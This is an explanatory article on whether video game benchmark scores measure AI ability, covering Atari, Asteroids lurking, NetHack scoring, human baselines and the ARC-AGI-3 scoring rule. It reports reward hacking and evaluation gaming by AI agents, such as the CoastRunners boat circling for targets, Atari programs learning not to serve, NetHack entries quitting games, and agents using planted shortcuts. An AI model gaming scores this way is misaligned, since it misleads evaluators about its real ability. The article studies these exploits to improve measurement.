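# Exploits in video game benchmarks and what they show about the validity of AI test scores

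## What a game score is supposed to measure

A video game benchmark is a fixed set of games with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. The score is meant to measure an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as planning or quick learning, but it can rise for reasons that have little to do with that ability. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested several learning programs on Tennis, a game for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. They also tested a control that took no action, and it got the best score. A player's score in Tennis falls when the opponent wins a point, and the control avoided losing points by never really playing.

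### Why games became tests

People competed on game scores long before AI researchers took an interest, first on arcade machines and later in speedruns, which are attempts to finish a game as fast as possible under published rules. Scores appeal to researchers largely because they are convenient. The game calculates them, so nobody has to judge the play. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that Bellemare and colleagues built to let programs play Atari games, reads the score from the running game and passes each change to the program as a reward or a penalty.

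Games can also be repeated quickly, because the software can run an Atari game at 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times its normal speed. In each trial, a learning program played 5,000 practice games and then 500 test games, each lasting up to five minutes. A trial could take 19 days of continuous play at normal speed, but takes under five hours at full speed, not counting the program's own computing time.

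Games also make it easy to score people and machines on the same scale. Bellemare and colleagues asked a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600 to play selected games five times each, and averaged the scores. They warned that these averages were not an accurate human standard, and their results support the warning. In Asterix, the beginner averaged 620 points, while a program that repeated a single joystick action for the whole game (the best of the 18 available) scored 650.

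These tests are human-driven, meaning that people supply an essential part of them. Speedrunners set the records that others try to beat. The Atari beginner supplied a human baseline, the result against which an AI's score is compared. In other tests, people are the opponents, or they play the game and a machine repeats their play.

### The main terms

The *construct* is the ability that a tester wants to measure. For the Atari platform game Montezuma's Revenge, it might be planning, since Bellemare and colleagues thought the game needed planning far beyond what their programs could do. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that, like planning, can't be measured directly, such as intelligence and extroversion. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues,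 illustrates it with the networking site LinkedIn, which congratulates fast players of its puzzle games on being "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Even if the site times the puzzles perfectly, the times are weak evidence about who is smarter.

An *exploit* is a strategy that gains score through a gap in the rules, the scoring or the software. Standing idle in Tennis exploits the scoring, because a player who does nothing scores higher than one who plays badly. A *glitch* is software behaviour that the game's makers did not intend, such as a wall that lets a character through at one particular angle. Glitches often make exploits possible, but standing idle in Tennis requires no fault in the software, and a glitch that only makes the picture flicker does not affect the score. *Evaluation gaming* is the broader term for raising a score by means that do not show the ability under test. It does not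 require an intention to deceive, so even a program that only stands idle can do it.

A *harness* is the software around an AI model that passes it observations, carries its memory, gives it tools and sends its actions to the game. A language model produces text, so the harness has to describe the screen to it and turn its reply into a button press. How the harness is set up can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such an increase on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

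*Tailoring* means preparing a player or system for a particular benchmark in a way that keeps its score from carrying over to unseen games. DISCO, one of the Atari programs, was meant to pick out the objects on the screen. Its designers tuned it on five games and it did reasonably well on those, but its performance dropped sharply on other games.

### Faking, exploiting and surprising play

People tend to call any score that looks wrong "cheating", which obscures the difference between faked results and exploits. A faked result misreports what happened. For example, a player might splice two recordings into one run, or secretly alter the game, so that the recorded performance never took place. With an exploit, the player really did earn the points, perhaps without breaking any rules, but the score may not measure what it is supposed to measure.

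A player may also do well in a way the designers did not foresee and still show the skill they wanted to measure. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games just mentioned, its makers expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. In other runs, the model kept notes on the games in an algebraic shorthand it invented. The benchmark is meant to reward learning an unfamiliar game in few moves, so the unexpectedly low move counts are a point in the model's favour.

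It is sometimes hard to tell an exploit from a clever solution. Suppose people need 20 moves to finish a level and an AI system finishes it in 2. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) considers this example, treats the short route as an exploit, and limits the credit that any one level can earn. But a player could also finish in two moves by seeing something the designers had missed. The number of moves isn't enough to tell which happened without knowing how the player found the route and what the test was for. The purpose matters because an unintended shortcut that interferes with a test of planning may be the desired result in a test of finding software faults.

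### Which claims a score can support

A genuine score is a fact about a run, and the question of validity arises when someone treats that score as evidence for a claim. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. They judge GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but want more argument from anyone who reads the same scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

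A single game run can also be good evidence for one claim and not for another. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 released a program that scores 100% on all of its public games by replaying moves that people had made. The score is worthless as evidence that the program can learn an unfamiliar game, but excellent evidence that a player can finish the games with those moves. The foundation's engineers use replays in this second way when they run recorded wins and losses through a new game to confirm that it behaves the same each time.

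Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the evaluation's set-up made that ability necessary for success. An agent can follow every rule and still spoil the measurement through ordinary steps such as opening a file or reusing feedback.

Requiring that points be obtainable only through the skill being tested would disqualify many tests, since there is nearly always another way to get them. Shao and colleagues therefore look for evidence about the particular run in their audits. For example, a maze game might leave its map in a folder that the player can open. The map undermines the score only if the player opens it, uses it to choose a route, and gets points for the result. If any of these steps is missing, the game has a weakness, but it did not inflate that score.

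Where the links hold, the size of the distortion is a simple difference:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score that the player got through the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. With invented numbers, suppose the maze game gives scores from 0 to 1 and an AI system gets 0.90 with the map. The testers delete the map, run the system again, and it gets 0.35. Then G = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and about three-fifths of the original score came from the map. Had the second run produced 0.88, G would be 0.02, and the map would have made almost no difference even though the system used it. (The gaps that Shao and colleagues measured in real benchmarks for AI agents ran from 0.45 to 1.00.)

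The formula needs a comparison score from a second run, a version of the task without the shortcut, or another defensible baseline. Without one, an auditor can still identify the exploit but can't measure its effect. A single pair of runs can also mislead, because if the system's score normally varies by 0.10 between attempts, a gap of 0.02 is not evidence of an effect. Someone also has to decide beforehand which way of playing was intended, and that requires a judgement about what the score is supposed to measure, which the formula can't provide.

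### How often benchmark makers argue for validity

The makers of a benchmark often do not explain why its scores support the claims they draw from them. Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The 29 experts who read these papers found that only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Some papers counted toward that figure merely for suggesting that their design better captured what users want.

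Definitions were more common, appearing in 78.2% of the papers, but nearly half were of contested notions such as harmlessness. About 41% of the papers therefore had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot easily tell whether a model's lead is real or due to chance. About a third compared models with a human baseline.

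These percentages are somewhat rough. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it covers few games, although one of its benchmarks tests planning by having models cross two-dimensional game maps. Still, the central finding would hold even if the percentages were well off, because if 65% of benchmarks had an argument for their validity, about a third would still have none.

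Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks. Weak construct validity and the gaming of results are among the recurring complaints. Because the review included only critical publications, it shows which problems worry researchers but not how common those problems are.

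### Two game benchmarks

The Arcade Learning Environment gives a program access to dozens of Atari 2600 games through one interface. By default, the program receives the screen, 160 pixels by 210, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. The benchmark is meant to measure general competence, the ability to do well across many different games without being tailored to any of them. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned their programs on five games and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. In 40 of the 55 games, a learning program beat the simple controls. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives three reasons why the games suit this purpose: they vary enough to demand general competence, they challenge people, and an independent party made them, which keeps out the experimenter's bias. However, the games' designers were making entertainment and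 had little reason to care whether a player who did nothing in Tennis would outscore one who tried.

ARC-AGI-3 makes nearly the opposite trade-off. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, launched it in March 2026 with games from its own studio, each meant to be unlike any existing game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing a key or selecting a cell. The grid changes only in response to the player, so quick reflexes don't help. The games come with no instructions. The standard prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but the model has to discover what counts as winning. The construct is the ability to learn an unfamiliar game, which *ARC-AGI-3* breaks down into exploring, modelling the rules, setting a goal and planning.

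Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. Anyone can inspect the 25 public games, while the foundation keeps another 110 private for scoring. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. The leading models scored below 1% at launch. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9% by September, depending on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, with a harness that uses the provider's own features.

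### The order of the checks

Anyone interpreting a game score can start with the scoring rule, since a rule that rewards the wrong thing affects every score under it. The next check is the human baseline, including who the people were and how well they knew the game. After that, one can examine the harness to see how much of the work the model did itself. Then one can look for glitches and ask whether the rules allow them, and test for tailoring by trying the player on unseen games. A system that passes these checks may still have weaknesses that only a hostile human opponent will find. The last check is whether the record is real, because the other checks don't matter if it isn't. Most of these checks also work, with some adjustment, on AI benchmarks without games.

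## Check what the scoring rule pays for

A scoring rule determines which events earn or lose points. The quickest way to find its gaps is to read it as someone who wants the highest score and doesn't care how the designers expected the game to go. Such a reader looks for the event that earns the most points for its risk, checks whether a player can make it happen repeatedly, and works out what would end the game. Players of the arcade game Asteroids did all of this within about three months, without seeing the program's code.

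### Hunting saucers in Asteroids

In Asteroids, which Atari released in December 1979, the player steers a small ship among drifting rocks and shoots them. A large rock is worth 20 points and breaks into two medium rocks worth 50 each, and each of those breaks into two small ones worth 100. Destroying a large rock and all its pieces therefore earns 20 + (2 × 50) + (4 × 100) = 520 points. A small flying saucer, which appears when few rocks are left, is worth 1,000 points and takes only one hit to destroy. The player gets an extra ship every 10,000 points.

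Ed Logg, the game's programmer, had added the saucer to stop players from hanging back. At first it fired straight at the player the moment it appeared. Field testers thought this unfair, so Logg made the first shot miss (Arcade Blogger, *Atari Asteroids*, 2018). That change made possible a tactic that became known as *lurking*. Players shot all but one or two small rocks, waited near the edge of the screen, and destroyed each saucer before it became dangerous. Shots that leave one side of the screen come back on the other, so a player could also hit a saucer on the far side by firing away from it. As long as a rock remained, saucers kept coming and no new wave of rocks began.

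The Stacks Reader's *Invasion of the Asteroids*, a magazine report from the time, describes how the news reached Atari. After six months of play, the best score in the company's engineering building was about 90,000, and the machine could not register a total above 99,990. When the engineers heard rumours of scores many times higher, they refused to believe them until a colleague drove the engineers to an arcade. Lurking also cost the machines' owners money, because they earned less from games that lasted 22 hours than from games that lasted 90 minutes.

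Atari offered the owners a replacement chip, which, according to the trivia site VGFacts, improved the saucers' shooting. The sequel, Asteroids Deluxe, added an enemy that broke into pieces and chased the player around the screen. Both changes made sitting and waiting more dangerous.

The magazine's reporter despised lurking but admitted that it took alertness and a steady eye. A lurker's high score showed good aim and great patience, but it was weak evidence that the player could steer through a crowded field of rocks. Nobody could tell from the machine's high-score table which of these abilities had put a player at the top.

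### A boat race that paid for targets

In Asteroids, a person had to notice the gap. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, and it can end up exploiting a gap that nobody has noticed, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored points.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for getting around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect the race well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The program it trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit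 other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

The people were presumably trying to win the race while the program collected targets, so that 20% gap doesn't measure racing skill. A tester who saw only the final scores would have wrongly concluded that the program was the better racer.

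DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as an example of *reward shaping*, the use of small rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is *potential-based*. In a potential-based scheme, every position has a value, and the reward for a move is the change in that value. Suppose the value is the distance covered along the course. A boat that moves 100 metres forward gains 100 points and loses them if it circles back, so a full circle earns nothing. (Most learning programs also discount later rewards, which complicates the formula but not the idea.) CoastRunners gave points for each target and never took any away, so every circle raised the score.

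OpenAI suggested remedies for training, such as learning from human demonstrations or people's ratings of the play. A tester can more easily record whether the boat finished the race and how long it took.

### Points and progress in NetHack

Recording whether players finish a game is less useful when none come close, as was the case with NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters. To finish, a player has to descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and climb back out, which players call *ascending*. The game awards points along the way for actions such as killing monsters, collecting gold and eating.

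In NetHack, points are only loosely connected to winning. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports an average score of 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000 winning human games. Yet a player can win, or "ascend", with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. The organisers of the challenge, a contest for AI programs, therefore ranked entries first by number of ascensions, then by median score and then by mean score. No program ascended, so median score determined the ranking.

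A median has its own flaw, because it doesn't change when the best scores rise. If five games score 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, the median is 5,000, and it would still be 5,000 if the best game scored 70,000. Entrants therefore had little reason to improve their best games and a strong reason to improve their poor ones, which usually involved weak starting characters. Some programs stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous but the game can't be won. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. Other programs quit a game once they had passed a certain score, to save evaluation time. The best entry built around a neural network quit 46% of its games.

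The winning program had a median score of 5,300, only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. One in 20 of its games with the Valkyrie, a strong character, passed 30,000, but how far they exceeded the median did not affect the ranking.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of six games for testing language models, replaced NetHack's points with a measure of progress. They took records of human games and calculated, for each dungeon level, how often a player who got that far went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which reflects how strong a character has become. An agent's progress is the higher of the two figures:

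progress = max(p_dungeon, p_experience)

The starting position counts as 0% and ascension as 100%. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

Collecting gold no longer helps under this rule, but someone trying to exploit it would soon find another way to raise the score. People who reach the tenth dungeon level have usually built up a character that can survive there, which is why many of them go on to win. A program could run down the stairs with a weak character and get the same credit, because the formula takes the higher figure and ignores the other. It might even descend by accident, since Hambro and colleagues note that characters sometimes fall through holes to deeper levels. The measure is still more closely tied to winning than points are, but its percentages describe human players' chances, not the agent's.

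Other researchers have made similar changes. *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark that uses text adventures from the game company Infocom, counts checkpoints on the way to the ending. The games' original points rewarded exploration and cleverness, and a player can finish some games, such as *Moonmist* and *Witness*, without earning every point. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains its NetHack agent on the game's points but mainly uses the BALROG measure to track progress.

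Other evidence supports the use of points. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) compared several ways of training NetHack agents and found that the methods with higher scores almost always did better on the other measures too, including dungeon depth. The authors call the score a reliable proxy for progress. This is compatible with the contest results. The weaker agents in the paper's experiments almost never left the first level, and at that stage more points mostly mean a better player. The contest entrants were further along and knew which statistic would decide the ranking.

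### Time limits on Atari

In some Atari games a competent program never dies, so the score depends on when the tester stops the game. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, give Atlantis and Enduro as examples. If an agent earns points at a steady rate, then

score ≈ points per minute × minutes allowed

and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* used 5 minutes, while most of the later papers used 30, so a reader who compared their results directly could mistake a longer game for a better program.

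A shared time limit removes that error but causes another. Three leading programs had almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived the full 30 minutes. The small differences between their scores were due to chance, not better methods. The limit also led Toromanoff and colleagues to conclude that the highest published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, was almost certainly wrong, because it looked impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

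They also measured the time limit's effect across many games. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, averaged 14.86% of the human world records with a 5-minute limit, 17.09% with 30 minutes and 24.54% with no limit.

The original reason for a time limit was that some games, including Tennis, might otherwise never end. The control in Bellemare and colleagues' experiments was designed to do nothing, but Toromanoff and colleagues report that learning programs learn to do the same by themselves. Early in training, a program acts almost at random and loses far more points than it wins, so it learns not to serve. A time limit ends the game, but the program can still avoid losing points by not serving.

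They propose dropping the overall limit (in practice, they set it at 100 hours) and stopping a game after five minutes without any reward. This ends the standoff in Tennis, as well as games stuck because of a software fault in BattleZone, which could last more than 20 hours. It would not stop an Asteroids lurker or the CoastRunners boat, since both collect points steadily. Serving in Tennis would also still lower the expected score of a program that is likely to lose the point.

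### The ARC-AGI-3 preview contest

The makers of ARC-AGI-3 watched people look for loopholes before the full benchmark existed. From 18 July to 19 August 2025, they ran a contest with three public games and three private ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, the contest ranked teams by how many levels of the private games they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties.

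The winner was StochasticGoose, which Dries Smit developed at the AI company Tufa Labs. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those more often. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. It did not need to understand the game, because enough useful clicks would eventually finish a level.

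ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) also gives each entry a percentage score that compares its number of actions with people's. Five of the entries show how much the order depends on the rule:

| Entry | Method | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search using a map of visited states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
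| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search using a map of visited states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

Blind Squirrel took second place because it finished more levels, but Fluxonian would have beaten it on the percentage score. Tomas Engine often crashed and finished only one level, yet it scored slightly higher than a program that finished 12. Counting levels favours endless search, while the preview's efficiency score gave a lot of credit to a player that finished one level efficiently and then stopped.

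*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) later showed how far search alone could go with Explore It Till You Solve It, a program that does no learning. It divides the screen into patches of a single colour, guesses which ones are buttons, records every state it reaches, and heads for the nearest state with an untried action. In repeated eight-hour runs it finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With 4,000 actions per game, a program that acted at random finished six private levels, against five for the best entry that used a language model. That entry had only one official run, so the difference of one level means little, but a test of understanding should not produce a near tie between them. ARC Prize acknowledged that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search".

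### How the 2026 score works

For the full benchmark, the foundation made efficiency the official score and changed how it counts. *ARC-AGI-3* defines Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) in stages. Each finished level receives a score

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the count of a middling first-time player. An unfinished level scores 0. The level scores then combine into a score for the game, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

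E = min(weights of finished levels / all weights, sum of (weight × S) / all weights)

The benchmark score is the average of E over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think or use tools for any length of time without lowering its score. The leaderboard lists the cost of each run separately. According to ARC Prize, the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% cost $26,000.

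**Squaring** the ratio of human actions to agent actions lowers the scores of inefficient agents. With a human baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one that takes 100 gets 1% instead of 10%. A search that needs thousands of actions per level scores almost zero. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. Even a system that finished every level would need to stay within about 1.17 times the human count to reach that score (1 / 1.17² ≈ 0.73), so blind search can't account for the result.

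**Weights.** Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, and they count for more: each level is weighted by its number. The preview games had 8 to 10 levels each. In a game of eight, the first level is worth 1/36 of the total, so a run like Tomas Engine's, which finished one level in one of three games, could now earn less than 1%. The game cap, the first term in the formula for E, limits an agent's score to the weighted share of levels it finishes. An agent that finishes only the first three levels of five cannot score above (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%, however quickly it played them.

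**Tests with random play.** The designers also tried to remove levels that a player could win by luck. They ran random players for up to a million steps, in which only the opening level could be beaten. Their standard was that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The first level of ls20, one of the public games, misses that standard, with a chance of exactly 1 in 355. The designers accept some luck on opening levels, which serve as tutorials, and the first of ls20's seven levels counts for only 1/28 of the game's score. These tests would not necessarily catch a program like StochasticGoose, which starts at random but learns where to click. The squaring is the main protection against that kind of search.

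To save money, the foundation stops an agent that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This cut-off can greatly lower an agent's score, because an agent has to finish each level to reach the next. The foundation considers the effect negligible because a level that slow would earn less than 4% anyway, but this leaves out the later levels that the agent may never reach. Suppose an agent can match the 10-action baseline on four levels of a five-level game but needs 60 actions to finish level 2. Without the cut-off, it would score 87%. If the cut-off ends its game, it scores 6.7%.

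The designers added the level cap of 1.15 because of shortcuts like the 2-action route through a 20-action level, where the ratio is 10 and its square is 100. Suppose an agent finds such a route on the first of five levels and scores 1% on each of the other four. Without the cap, level 1 alone would contribute 100 / 15, or 667%, and the agent would receive the maximum game score of 100%. With the cap, it gets less than 10%. The cap limits how much an exploit can distort the score, but the 2-action route still scores higher than playing the level at the human pace.

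The paper gives two values for this cap. Its text sets the maximum level score at 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of 1.15² = 1.3225, or about 132%. The current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, agrees with the text. It squares the ratio first and allows a level score of "at most 1.15". ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* also agrees, and announced a rise in the cap from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize raised it because a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still end up below 100%.

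The difference can matter for strong agents. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each of five levels, and an agent takes 8 on each of the first four and 16 on the last. It scores 100% under the published formula and 89.7% under the documented rule. The documentation is the better guide to current scores, so anyone who recalculates results from the paper's formula may get higher numbers than the official ones.

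### Which agent should rank higher

The parts of the rule can combine to rank agents in a surprising order. For example, a game might have five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. Agent A finishes all five in 20 actions each. Agent B finishes the first three in 10 actions each but never gets past the fourth.

Agent A scores (10 / 20)² = 25% on every level, so its game score is 25%. Agent B scores 100% on levels 1 to 3 and 0 on the others, so its game score is (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. Agent B ranks well above Agent A, although only Agent A finished the game.

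| Agent | Levels finished | Actions per level | Score with the plain ratio | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| B | 3 of 5 | 10 | 40% | 40% |

Without the squaring, A would win by 50% to 40%. A would also have won under the preview's rule, which counted levels. To overtake B under RHAE, A would have to cut its play to 15 actions per level, which would raise its score to 44.4%.

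The ranking favors players that use few moves to find out what a game requires and then do it. The designers define intelligence as efficiency, and they argue that a system that tries many options blindly is less intelligent than one that quickly forms an idea of how the game works. Fewer actions also mean less exposure to a task's dangers. The designers consider the plain ratio too lenient because it gives half credit for taking twice as many actions as a person, which makes it hard to separate near-human play from clearly worse play. They add that the game cap ensures that finishing more levels is always rewarded.

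The defence is convincing for the kind of search that won the preview. It is less convincing for Agent A, which took only twice as many actions as a person and is unlikely to have solved five levels by blind trial. A also finished the two hardest levels, which the designers say require the fullest understanding of the game. The claim about the game cap is true for a single agent, whose score can't fall when it finishes another level, but an agent that finishes more levels than another won't necessarily rank higher. The argument for a harsher penalty also doesn't justify squaring in particular, and a milder penalty could put A ahead.

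Which agent is better depends on the use. Someone might reasonably prefer B for work in which every wrong move has serious consequences, while someone who needs the whole job done would prefer A. Readers can't choose from the RHAE score alone, because 40% may come from three levels played at the human pace or from five played more slowly. The preview's results table gave the number of levels and actions beside each score, so readers can apply either standard.

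## Check which humans the score is compared with

Game scores are often given as a percentage of human performance, which depends as much on the human chosen for comparison as on the AI system. In Breakout, an Atari game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, one program's score was 1,327% of one human standard and 46% of another.

### The human-normalised score

Atari researchers usually convert points into a *human-normalised score*:

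human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

All three terms are game scores. "Random" is the score a program gets by choosing its actions at random, so 0% means no better than random play and 100% means equal to the chosen human. A program whose game score is halfway between the two gets 50%.

The conversion lets researchers combine games with very different scoring ranges. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives the example of Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and Chopper Command, where they run up to 999,900. Pong would barely affect an average of raw scores.

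Researchers summarise scores across dozens of games with a mean or a median, and the two can be far apart. The Atari program Rainbow had a mean of about 800% of the human score and a median of about 200%, because a few enormous scores pulled up the mean. Both figures sound superhuman, but what they show depends on which human the program was compared with.

### The tester behind the Atari baseline

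In most Atari papers, the human score came from one professional games tester. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used the tester's scores in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which introduced the learning program DQN (Deep Q-Network). The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times, for at most five minutes each time. The sound was off, and the tester could not pause the game or reload a saved position. The average score from those attempts became the 100% mark.

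The tester played games for a living but was nearly new to each of these, and Toromanoff and colleagues call the result a beginner baseline. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester averaged 31.8 and DQN averaged 401.2:

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 1,327%

The world record is 864 points. With the record holder as the human, the same DQN score gives

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7) = 46%

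DQN scored far higher at Breakout than someone who had played it for an afternoon, but less than half as high as the record holder.

The formula can also exaggerate a lead when the human barely beats random play. In Video Pinball, random play scored about 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684. DQN scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester, but its normalised score was 2,539% because the tester scored only about 1,000 points more than random play. A very high percentage may therefore reflect a weak human result, so the raw scores are worth looking up.

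### World records as the baseline

Toromanoff and colleagues applied the usual formula, which sets the tester's score at 100%, to world records for 58 Atari games from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game records. The median record scored about 4,400% and the mean was about 99,300%. In a typical game, the record holder's lead over random play was therefore about 44 times the tester's.

Toromanoff and colleagues then set the 100% mark at the human world record. Rainbow's median score fell from about 200% to 4.20%, although the program and its play had not changed. It beat the record in two games. A score between 1% and 10% counts as "poor" on the five-grade scale they proposed.

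In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) reported a program that beat 22 human world records. Its mean human-normalized score was 9,621% and its median was 1,146%.

Mean scores can also mislead when they are measured against human records. Fan gives Agent57 a mean of 126% of the records and GDI-H3, a version of the newer program, a mean of 154%. But GDI-H3 beat only 22 of the 57 records, so its mean doesn't show that it generally beats record holders. For example, a program that scores 520% of the record in one game and 40%, 30% and 30% in three others has a mean of 155%, though it has beaten only one record. Toromanoff and colleagues limited the effect of very high scores by capping each game's score at 200%.

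Since 2020, Atari has therefore no longer been useful for testing whether a program can outscore a person with two hours' practice. As of 2021, however, programs had beaten fewer than half of the human records.

### A record holder or a newcomer

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that programs should be compared with the human record holder, as does Fan. They reason that a program should beat the best humans to be called superhuman, and that the tester's scores understate what people can do. Other fields already compare programs with the best humans. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, became famous for beating the champion Lee Sedol.

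There are good objections. A record is the best result from a great many attempts by a great many people, while researchers normally report a program's average. Record holders also played for hours, and Rainbow's 4.20% came from games that stopped after 30 minutes. (Some records may also be false, which is a separate check.)

The time limit explains little of Rainbow's gap. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained the program under stricter conditions, its median score was 2.61% of the records with a 30-minute limit and 2.83% without one. Comparing a best result with an average is harder to correct for. This mismatch makes the record a demanding standard for "superhuman" and a poor guide to how well people usually play.

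When the claim is about learning, a human newcomer is the better comparison, but the program must be a newcomer too. Rainbow trained on 200 million frames of each game, which Fan converts to 38.5 days of continuous play. The human tester had about two hours, so Rainbow had over 450 times as much practice. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play. Fan points out that nobody can have practiced that long before setting an Atari record, because the games were not yet that old.

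The usual Atari baseline was therefore a poor fit for both claims. The tester was too inexperienced to represent the best human play, and the programs had practised far too long to be compared with a beginner. A score of 200% showed only that a program with weeks of practice outscored a person with hours of it.

### Who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to compare people and models that are new to its games. The organisers held the human tests in San Francisco, did not select people for puzzle skills, and allowed each person one attempt at a game. ARC Prize says that people and models received the same prompt and the same list of available actions, and that the organisers did not mention AI testing to the participants.

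According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, 135 of which were included in the benchmark. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Staff asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes on one game and ended the attempt after 30.

The rule that at least two of a game's ten players must finish it is a lenient test of whether people in general can. If only one person in ten could finish a game, the chance of finding at least two among ten random players would still be 26%:

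1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

When a game failed the test, its developer could revise it and try again. Most of the public games did better than the minimum. According to ARC Prize's figures, 16 of the 25 public games, some of which had more than ten players, had at least five finishers. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80.

The human baseline for a level comes from the people who completed it. ARC Prize ranks them by number of actions, fewest first, and takes the *upper median*, which is the middle player or, for an even number of players, the one of the middle two who used more actions. In its example, third place sets the baseline whether four or five people complete the level.

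Because the foundation does this separately for each level, the baseline for a whole game can combine several people's results. Later levels also have data from fewer people, because players drop out. Applied to the 14 players of bp35, the rule makes the slower of two people the baseline for the ninth and last level, which carries a fifth of the game's weight. One person's luck could noticeably change an AI system's score on that level.

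ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median after finding a level where an unlucky early choice put the lowest move count out of reach. It estimates that this switch and the higher cap on level scores together changed scores by about half a percentage point, for both people and AI.

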